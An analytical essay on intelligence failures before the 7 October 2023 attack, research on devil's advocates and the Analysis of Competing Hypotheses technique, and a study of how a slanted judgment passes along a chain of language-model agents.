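On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The official evidence on why Israel was unprepared comes mostly from the army's investigations of itself. An order halted the State Comptroller of Israel's (2025) audits, delaying them by about 15 months. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission like the Agranat Commission on the third anniversary of the attack.

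The Israeli army presented its main findings on the October 7 attack in February 2025. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes from an English summary in which the army admits that it had misunderstood Hamas for many years. It had wrongly assumed that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports from the findings that after eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the prevailing belief was that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and that Israel had effectively deterred it from major action.

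Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) describes the policy that went with this belief. Israel tried to preserve long periods of calm by improving living conditions in Gaza, which it thought would reduce Hamas's motivation to fight. The army now says that Hamas systematically used deception to encourage this view. Calm was weak evidence of deterrence, since Hamas would keep quiet whether it was afraid to fight or preparing a surprise. An analyst who counted each quiet month as new proof of deterrence would have grown steadily more confident for little reason.

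In 2022 military intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas plan, which it codenamed Jericho Wall, to overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack Israeli communities. JNS reports that officers dismissed it as unrealistic. During the war that followed the October 2023 attack, according to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence officers learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times without their noticing, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023.

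The pattern of 1973 recurred the night before the 2023 attack. Intelligence officials saw several warning signs, including suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the army's inquiry found that officials had a plausible explanation for each sign, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack. If any of those earlier incidents were among the near-invasions, the officials were treating preparations for an attack as proof that such signs were harmless.

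A panel of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In its official summary, published in November 2025 and quoted by JNS, the panel concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The six main causes listed by Israel National News include Israel's mistaken perception of the threat from Hamas and the failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan.

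The chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate the handling of that plan, and Israel National News reported in July 2026 that Numa was still investigating. The testimony he has heard is known from press reports. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, some senior officers who studied the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had discovered its core in 2018. People familiar with the discussions think commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known this.

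The framing also affected the army's wording. In November 2022, Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, devoted one page of a 60-page summary to a large above-ground assault and called it a "raid" rather than an "invasion". Its most extreme scenario for an attack without warning had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. In the 2023 attack, thousands crossed at more than 100 points, according to the journalist Amos Harel, quoted by the German broadcaster DW.

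### The warnings of September 2023

The public knows what the review department did before the attack from the press, and mostly from one letter. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by Israel's Channel 12 television, which quoted a letter that the unnamed head of the department wrote on 3 December 2023. In it he says that he challenged the assessment that Hamas wanted quiet:

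- on 21 September, in a note to senior military and political decision-makers
- on 26 September, in a second such note, and the same day in a speech at the directorate's annual assessment meeting
- on 27 September, at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery.

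The letter has limits as evidence. He wrote it two months after the attack, when everyone in military intelligence had reason to show they had seen it coming, and Channel 12 quoted the letter rather than the notes. The Cipher Brief also describes two assessments from September 2023, in which the head of the unit argued that Hamas's view of the world had changed. The army could easily check the claimed dates and wide distribution, so an outright invention is unlikely.

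If the letter is accurate, the warning was right about Hamas's intentions but did not necessarily describe the kind of attack that was coming. "Confrontation" could mean another round of rocket fire, and Ynetnews reports that the General Staff saw rockets as the main threat from Gaza. An officer who fully believed the notes could still have prepared for the wrong kind of attack. To change the defence of the border, someone would have had to connect the argument about Hamas's motives to the Jericho Wall plan.

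The head of the department was not alone in warning of war. In *7 October*, the former intelligence officer Shmuel Bar (2024) writes that military intelligence and the Shin Bet had each issued two documents with strategic warnings before the attack. He quotes them as warning that the "danger of war has increased", and adds that another was due to go out on 8 October.

A second group of appointed critics in Israel came to the opposite conclusion. According to Ynetnews, the army set up red teams in the weeks before the attack to re-examine its basic assumptions about Hamas, including the belief that Israel had deterred it. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation, which largely matched the existing view. A decision-maker who received both opinions that week would have heard one appointed critic dispute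 the consensus and several broadly support it.

According to DW, the army's inquiry concluded that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" This seems to conflict with the account of an officer who says he raised that question at two meetings, but both can be true if he spoke and nobody took up the point. The published accounts do not record how his listeners answered, so it is impossible to tell whether they considered his argument and rejected it or simply expected him to disagree.

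### Whether people discount an appointed critic

These events may show that a critic whose job is to disagree is easy to ignore. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested this in the laboratory and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Partitions separated the participants, who communicated by computer, but the experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured a low award. Each learned that two others agreed with her, while the fourth person either also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

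Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, the opposite of what the technique is meant to achieve.

People may discount a devil's advocate even when they know she means what she says. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates who made the same arguments, in groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One advocate's real opinion was unknown, one was known to disagree with her arguments, and one was known to believe them. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to produce more solutions, and more creative ones; the advocate known to believe her arguments did no better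 than the other two.

Because the scripts were identical, this is good evidence that assigning someone to argue a position weakens the argument. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how people thought and how many solutions they produced, not whether they reached the right answer. Their devil's advocates also held the role for a single session and had no evidence of their own, whereas the Israeli department's officers could draw on intelligence and a reputation.

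Another common explanation is that appointed critics don't try very hard. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a management book, argues that they have little to gain from zealously challenging the majority. The explanation might apply to the red teams, but it doesn't apply to an officer who, by his own account, made the same case four times in a week.

Sincere critics in Israel, including the officer reprimanded in 1973, fared no better than assigned ones, which is the larger difficulty. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes junior analysts and border observers who repeatedly reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Shortly before the 2023 attack, one of them, a sergeant known as "V", wrote to senior intelligence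 officers that Hamas had practised the Jericho Wall plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

Hanauer and Connell put much of the blame on rank, and on contempt for the views of women, who served as the border observers. They also fault Israeli intelligence for having few formal ways to challenge an assumption. Together, the warnings suggest that the organisation discounted nearly everyone who contradicted the belief about deterrence, including people whose job was to challenge it.

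An appointed critic may still help when some listeners already have doubts. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups of three that divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Some groups disagreed at the start, and some had a member assigned to play devil's advocate. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to keep backing a losing choice.

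By that standard, Israel was in a poor position in 2023. Bar-Joseph thinks that most of the directorate shared the mistake, unlike in 1973, and blames "intolerable conformity" at the top of the military. Ynetnews reports testimony to Numa's team that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. When senior officers heard the review department's argument, probably few of their colleagues in the room even partly agreed with it.

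### What one failure can show

On the other reading, the 2023 failure is weak evidence of how often the review department helped. A surprise attack leads to inquiries and leaked letters, but the public never hears about a memo from the department that persuades analysts to correct an estimate. To judge the department fairly, someone would have to count how many of its papers since the 1970s were right, how many changed an estimate and how many raised a false alarm, and all those papers are secret.

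I would not infer from two well-known dissents that went unheeded, in 2006 and 2023, that the department was useless.

The false alarms matter because they determine how much weight a dissent deserves. Suppose that one in twenty of the directorate's estimates is badly wrong. If the department objects to every estimate, an objection leaves the chance of error at 5%, and a reader can learn something only from the arguments. Suppose instead that it objects to nine in ten of the wrong estimates but only one in ten of the right ones. The chance that an estimate is wrong, given an objection, is then

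(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

The estimate is still more likely right than wrong, but a 32% chance of having misjudged an enemy is enough reason to move troops or look for more evidence. So readers may be acting reasonably when they discount a critic who always objects, though doing so does harm on the rare occasion when the critic has found something. Kuperwasser's department was somewhere between these extremes because it deliberately wrote about unlikely disasters.

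The same arithmetic applies to a chain of agents. A reviewer agent told to argue against every conclusion will nearly always object, so the next agent learns little from the fact that it objected. An agent that re-derives the answer independently is free to agree, so its disagreement is informative. Developers can also do the count that outsiders can't do for Israel. They can run a chain on hundreds of questions with known answers, with and without the reviewer, and record the errors the reviewer corrects and the right answers it spoils.

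## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, tested on analysts

Richards Heuer devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for CIA analysts working on particularly difficult problems. Analysts apply it to their own work, so it doesn't depend on an appointed critic whom colleagues may ignore. It is now one of the best-known structured analytic techniques.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. The government's handbook for analysts calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to absorb. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

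Researchers have tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on people. They found little sign that it makes conclusions more accurate or frees people from a first impression, although it does seem to help analysts recognise which evidence matters.

### Heuer's eight steps

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of his 1999 book, Heuer describes how he thinks most analysts work. They pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. They may never notice that the same evidence supports other answers equally well. His alternative has eight steps:

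1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis.
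4. Refine the matrix by reconsidering the hypotheses and removing evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions about how likely each hypothesis is, by trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, not just the likeliest.
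8. Say which future observations would suggest that events are taking a different course.

Heuer considers step 3 perhaps the most important. The analyst compares one piece of evidence with every hypothesis before moving on to the next piece. This should reveal which evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. In Heuer's example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but the temperature has little diagnostic value for determining which illness it is.

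A matrix for the stolen customer database might look like this, on a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | The employee did it | An outsider used her password | A faulty backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her account downloaded the database | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She had complained about her pay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The login came from a foreign address | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Her inbox contained a phishing email | 0 | 2 | 0 |
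| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | 0 | −2 |

All three hypotheses explain the first row, so it is not diagnostic and the analyst can remove it in step 4. The foreign address is the most diagnostic item, and in step 6 the analyst would go back to check that it was recorded correctly.

### Counting only the evidence against

In step 5, Heuer says that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses (marks for inconsistent evidence) is probably the most likely. He reasons that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, but one clearly inconsistent fact may be enough to reject it. In later versions of ACH, the analyst scores each hypothesis by adding up its negative ratings and ignoring the positive ones.

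In the database example, the rule ranks the outsider first, which seems sensible. But the phishing email doesn't affect the totals, even though it is good evidence for an outsider.

Mandel and colleagues use an example with five pieces of evidence and two hypotheses to show how badly scoring by negative ratings alone can go wrong. Hypothesis A has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Four of the five items strongly support A, while only one supports B, and less strongly. Yet B ranks higher because its negative total is −1 and A's is −2.

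To see what the rule throws away, suppose that the ratings from −2 to 2 mean that the evidence is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% likely if the hypothesis is true. If the items are independent, the probability of seeing all five is

- under A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066
- under B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026.

The evidence therefore favours A by about 2.5 to 1. Different percentages would give different odds, but any sensible calculation would include the four strong items.

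The rule is based on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues reply that Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Intelligence analysts usually ask about particular events, such as whether a country is building a weapon, and can seldom answer those questions with a single fact.

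Small differences in how people use the scale can also reverse the result. In another of Mandel and colleagues' examples, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. But they disagree about how strong an inconsistency must be to deserve −2, so their totals for B are −6, −5 and −3. Under the rule, the first analyst prefers A, the second has a tie and the third prefers B. (The paper states the first and third verdicts the wrong way round, but the point holds.)

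The rule also favours hypotheses that are hard to contradict. "Iraq has weapons and is hiding them well" is consistent with inspectors finding nothing, so an analyst could give it no minus for that finding. But suppose inspectors would find nothing half the time if Iraq were hiding weapons, and every time if it had none. Finding nothing should then double the odds that Iraq had none. A matrix that only records "consistent" in both columns would not show that difference.

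Heuer calls the count of minuses a rough ranking, suggests that analysts might replace the symbols with probabilities, and writes that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who follows that advice could avoid all of these problems, but not because of the scoring rule.

### A problem with a known answer

To test whether ACH improves accuracy, researchers need a problem with a correct answer. Mandel and colleagues invented a region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, who make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. These percentages are the base rates, the probabilities before seeing any evidence. The government has captured a randomly chosen inhabitant, and analysts must judge his tribe from twelve characteristics. A truth serum guarantees that his answers about them are accurate.

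The analysts learned how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The next table shows, for each characteristic, the percentage of each tribe that matches the captive. Where he lacks the characteristic, the figure is 100% minus the published one.

| The captive | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 40 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses social media | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
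| Speaks Zebin | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Is employed | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not practise a religion | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Is not from a large family | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Was not educated to age 16 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Does not have high social status | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Speaks Zimban | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Has no political affiliation | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
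| Does not have fair skin | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Under Bayes's rule, you multiply the twelve figures for a tribe to find how likely a member is to match the captive in every respect, then multiply by the tribe's base rate. You then divide each tribe's result by the total of all four to get the probability that the captive belongs to that tribe.

| Tribe | Matches per million members | Base rate | Matches × base rate | Probability |
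|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 9.27 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 8% |
| Bango | 4.12 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Conda | 8.54 | 0.30 | 2.56 | 46% |
| Dengo | 3.80 | 0.45 | 1.71 | 31% |

These match the answers in the paper. They depend on the characteristics being independent within each tribe, so that, for example, Conda who speak Zebin are no more or less likely than other Conda to speak Zimban. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the problem guarantees this, but they found no sign that the analysts had assumed otherwise.

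The base rates matter more here than the evidence. The twelve characteristics together favour the Acanda over the Dengo by only 2.4 to 1, while the base rates favour the Dengo by 9 to 1. An analyst who ignored the base rates but did everything else correctly would conclude that the captive was most likely Acanda, with a probability of 36%, when the Acanda are actually the least likely of the four.

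ACH has no step for base rates, although an analyst could add them to the list of evidence. Suppose an analyst rates a characteristic −2 for a tribe if it fits 10% of the members, −1 if it fits 25% or 40%, and 0 or higher otherwise. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie on −7, although their probabilities are 8%, 15% and 46%, and the Dengo, the second most likely tribe, come last on −9. Different cut-offs would change the totals, but these are quite natural ones.

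### What fifty analysts did

Fifty British intelligence analysts worked on the problem during a training course. They were 28 years old on average and had about 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half of them to learn ACH in a half-day course first and then use it. The other half took the course afterwards.

The comparison group received instructions to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The experiment therefore compared the full ACH procedure with a short reminder of its main ideas, rather than with no guidance.

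Mandel and colleagues studied the analysts' final probabilities. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written workings. The two papers describe one experiment, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for each tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
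| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the Conda as likeliest | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on key evidence | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

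The error is the average distance between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. About a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

The ACH group's error was larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 25 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to an 11-point increase in error. The difference also almost disappeared once the researchers corrected totals that exceeded 100%. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that ACH helps much on a problem like this, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

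ACH clearly helped analysts judge which evidence was useful, but this didn't make them more accurate. In the comparison group, analysts who were better at judging usefulness also tended to give better probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues suggest that analysts learn how useful each item is by going through the evidence row by row, then lose much of that knowledge when they combine the items with a crude sum. They did not expect this result and say it should be replicated.

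Neglect of base rates may be another reason. Thirteen untrained analysts took base rates into account, but only three trained analysts did, perhaps because the matrix had no obvious place for them.

Dhami and colleagues found that most of the trained analysts didn't follow ACH. Only five of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the rule requires, while 19 counted evidence both for and against, and only 11 produced the revised matrix as instructed. A defender of ACH could object to the test on these grounds, and a longer course might have led to better results. But the analysts who also counted supporting evidence were arguably correcting a flaw in the method, and many working analysts may get no more training than this.

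### What averaging added

Mandel and colleagues then tried to improve the answers without asking the analysts to do anything more. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. If someone gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. This reduced the average error across the 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than the original.

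A large part of the improvement from averaging the analysts' answers is arithmetic. If you average enough random answers that each add up to 100%, you end up close to 25% for each of the four tribes, and giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of only 13 points. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, and they warn against reading too much into the result. Copying the four base rates would have produced an error of 10 points, almost as good as the averaged answers of 50 trained and untrained analysts.

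Still, as the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the order of the four tribes became steadily more accurate, which did not happen with random answers. Each analyst had a little information mixed with a lot of noise, and averaging partly cancelled out the noise.

Most of the reduction in error came from adding a second analyst and then a third. The researchers found no significant gain from any single addition after that. A manager could therefore get much of the benefit by asking three people to work on a problem separately.

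Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If all 50 analysts had ignored the base rates but otherwise calculated perfectly, each would have given the Acanda 36%, and the average would also have been 36%. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, which is more likely if they haven't seen each other's answers. But it can still work when they have some contact. Mandel and colleagues cite a study of a classified prediction market in which American analysts could see the combined forecast as they made their own. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the agencies produced in the usual way.

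### Starting from a misleading impression

The analysts in the tribes experiment received all the evidence at once, and nobody gave them an initial theory. The experiment therefore tested whether ACH makes people more accurate, but not whether it can free them from an early framing.

An older experiment shows how strong an early impression can be. In 1989, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts to predict which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. The analysts then received three batches of reports that supported the two most likely routes equally. Their confidence in their first choice was generally high and tended to rise. They usually recognised reports that contradicted their choice, but gave them less weight and sometimes took them for deliberate deception.

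Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH would prevent this. Researchers often cite the study as Lehner and colleagues, because a 2008 version appeared with Paul Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, investigated a real explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. There were three possible causes:

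- a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard
- friction had produced a spark
- the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others.

Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, and divided 100 points among the three possible causes after each batch. The first two batches contained no evidence against any of the causes, and favoured the ramming and the planted device. Evidence against those two came later, and the researchers considered friction the best supported cause by the end.

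Both groups kept their first impression and still ranked ramming first at the end. Average confidence in friction rose from 23 points to 32 in the ACH group and fell slightly, from 30 to 28.5, in the other group. The difference favours ACH, but with only 12 people in each group and very large variation between participants, it could easily be due to chance. Participants also disagreed with the researchers about how strong some of the evidence was, so some may have had good reason not to change their minds.

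Cheikes and colleagues found clearer evidence about how the bias worked. Participants gave more weight to evidence for whatever they already believed, but they rarely mistook supporting evidence for contradicting evidence, or the reverse. Of 984 ratings of evidence that the researchers considered relevant to a hypothesis, only 14 were in the opposite direction to the researchers' own.

ACH reduced this bias only in people who had never worked as analysts. The researchers measured the correlation between a participant's confidence in a hypothesis and how strongly that person rated the next batch of evidence as favouring it. Among people without analysis experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, not a significant difference.

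These results are weak evidence that ACH works for beginners but not for professionals. The result for beginners compares seven people with five, and the experienced analysts had less bias to remove. The ACH group also rated evidence as they read it, while the others rated it all at the end, although the researchers found no sign that this timing had affected the ratings.

In a later British experiment, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received evidence (Whitesmith, 2019, as reported in Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). Participants used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence agencies, on a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The groups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

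The make-up of a group may also matter. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Every kind of group showed confirmation bias, but the bias was stronger when members started with similar beliefs. Because all the groups used ACH, the study can't show whether the technique helped, but it suggests that filling in a matrix together doesn't replace having members who disagree.

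### Trials with vaguer evidence

Intelligence analysts more often read that something is "likely", according to a "fairly reliable" source, than get an exact figure, such as 75% of a tribe using social media. Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on this vaguer kind of evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists.

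In one case, a background check suggested that the suspect was likely to be a street artist. An informant whose reliability nobody could judge agreed, but a completely reliable informant said he was a gang member. Before seeing any cases, each participant had assigned probabilities to descriptions such as "likely" and "completely reliable". The researchers used these to calculate what each participant should have concluded.

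ACH made no significant difference to how close people came to that answer. On average, they correctly named the suspect's likelier category, by their own standards, about 65% of the time. Both groups were also far too cautious. After the researchers adjusted each pair of probabilities to add up to 100%, the average answer was 13 points from 50%, when it should have been 33 points from it.

The study also tested whether people would give the same answer to two cases that were identical except that the labels "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped. ACH users' answers to the two cases differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the other participants, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also tended to rate a report as favouring whichever hypothesis it mentioned, even if they had said that such a report was no better than a coin toss.

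In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), two items of evidence always occurred together, so the second added nothing to the first. People using ACH tended to score them as independent evidence, a mistake that is especially relevant to a chain of agents. They did so even more when the researchers made the connection more obvious. An analyst can therefore double count a source in a matrix as easily as in an ordinary report, because each item gets its own row.

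Other researchers have tested parts of ACH or alternatives to it. In one experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university chose between two hypotheses using twelve pieces of evidence. Some read the evidence as text, some saw it in Heuer's matrix, and some saw it in a matrix with the hypotheses down the side. Only the last format made people significantly less likely to choose the hypothesis supported by more pieces of evidence. The experiment tested how to lay out a table, so it has little bearing on the rest of the procedure.

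The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who were starting a course. About two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly everyone who used both kinds responded correctly when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who relied only on contrary evidence. If most analysts already weigh both sides, a rule to ignore supporting evidence could make their judgements worse. The evidence in these problems was already rated, so they didn't test whether an analyst with a favourite theory would rate it fairly.

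A more flexible procedure than ACH may work better. In an experiment funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, online participants with university degrees worked without help, used a technique with a fixed sequence of steps, or used a more flexible one. Those using the flexible technique produced the best reasoning. The fixed technique resembled ACH but had no matrix and took supporting evidence into account. The researchers assessed the quality of participants' reasoning, not whether their conclusions were right.

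### The case for ACH

The first known experiment on ACH was more favourable. Robert Folker compared ACH with less formal methods at the Joint Military Intelligence College and found that ACH had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Cheikes and colleagues describe his results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to only one of his two problems.

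A 2017 review still judged the evidence for ACH highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion, and a later review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit. Mandel co-authored several of the unfavourable trials, so the evidence against ACH comes partly from one group of researchers. But Whitesmith's result and the Iowa experiment are independent of that group.

Supporters have a better argument about what the experiments left out. In a 2009 lecture, Heuer said that researchers should judge ACH by the quality of the analysis, since a careful analyst can be wrong and a careless one can be lucky. By that standard, the tribes experiment looks better for ACH, because the trained analysts were more likely to use all the evidence, identify what was diagnostic and test how far their conclusions depended on it. These habits might help more on a real problem, where an analyst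 can recheck doubtful evidence, than on an invented one where every figure is certain. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help on such an easy problem, there is no strong reason to expect it to help on a harder one.

The matrix also records the analyst's reasoning, so a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can look for the exact cell where their judgments differ. In 2002, a shared matrix would have shown that the Department of Energy and the CIA had incompatible reasons for reaching the same conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme. Most of the experiments had people work alone and scored their answers, so they didn't test whether a matrix helps someone else find a mistake.

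Heuer also reports that people who use ACH commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew. This lower confidence could be useful even if their first choice stays the same, and it might have helped the analysts who worked on Iraq.

Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH may harm the best analysts most, by diverting their attention from the problem to the procedure, while perhaps helping the weakest. The Iowa results for people without experience would fit this, but nobody has tested it properly.

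### The hypothesis nobody listed

ACH can't identify the true explanation if it isn't on the list. Without the outsider's column in the matrix for the stolen database, the employee scores best, with −1 against −2 for the faulty backup. The foreign address and the phishing email are still there, but analysts can only judge which of two wrong explanations fits them less badly. Averaging doesn't help either, because nobody gives a probability to an explanation that isn't there. The same is true when a developer gives the procedure to a language model.

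Heuer knew this, and he recommends a varied group for step 1 because people are "actually rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities". He is more optimistic when he discusses India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised American intelligence. He argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have considered the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding it. But he had the benefit of hindsight, and nothing in the eight steps guarantees that the analysts who presumed that Iraq had weapons would have listed the possibility that it had none.

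The main experiments can't show whether ACH helps people come up with more hypotheses, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses: four tribes, three causes of an explosion, or two kinds of graffiti artist. Of the studies Dhami and colleagues describe, the closest to a test involved 27 junior engineers without analytic experience. Those who used ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those who used two other techniques.

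Step 2 might still help analysts escape a framing, because it has them ask what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. Someone who asks that about an outsider will think of looking for a phishing email. In most experiments, however, participants couldn't look for more evidence. In one exception, 191 law students read about a suspect and then chose which further questions to investigate. Those trained in ACH mostly chose questions that might clear him, but so did those who had only read about cognitive bias.

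## A political judgment passed along a chain of three models

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) used 32 political cases to test how a slanted judgment passes along a chain of three language model agents. They slanted the first agent's judgment, left the other two agents alone and measured how much of the slant reached the end. The slant weakened at each handoff, but some of it remained at the third agent, and the agents' written reasons gave almost no sign of where it had come from.

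In 2025, campaigners in Taiwan tried to recall dozens of legislators (remove them by public vote before their terms ended). Hsu and colleagues had chains of three agents act as political commentators and judge these recalls. The agents ran on commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Some chains used one model throughout, and others used each model once, in every possible order.

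All the agents saw the same official evidence on a case, including background from Wikipedia and public statements from Facebook. Each gave a stance from −3 (strongly oppose the recall) to +3 (strongly support it), a confidence score and a short reason. In the main condition, the first agent also saw ten real pro-recall comments from the social network Threads. The later agents saw no comments and had no indication that any existed. Each received the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason, with the note "for reference only; form your own judgment from the evidence".

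That note makes the experiment a fairly gentle test, since many real chains pass on earlier output as material to build on.

### How far the slant travelled

Wording alone can change a model's decision, so it isn't surprising that the comments shifted the first agent's judgment. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of the same life-or-death vote. The models chose the cooperative option in 4.3% of trials with one description and 68.8% with the other. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded moral, medical and legal cases without changing the facts, and models reversed 28.6% of their decisions on average. Neutral paraphrases also reversed about 18%, so much of the effect was ordinary instability. Both studies tested models working alone, so they can't show how a second or third agent would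 respond to the first agent's judgment.

To isolate the effect of the comments, Hsu and colleagues ran every chain again without them and subtracted one result from the other. The next table gives the average difference on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Agent | Shift towards the comments | Share of the first agent's shift |
|---|---|---|
| First, which saw the comments | +0.171 | 100% |
| Second | +0.105 | 61% |
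| Third | +0.078 | 46% |

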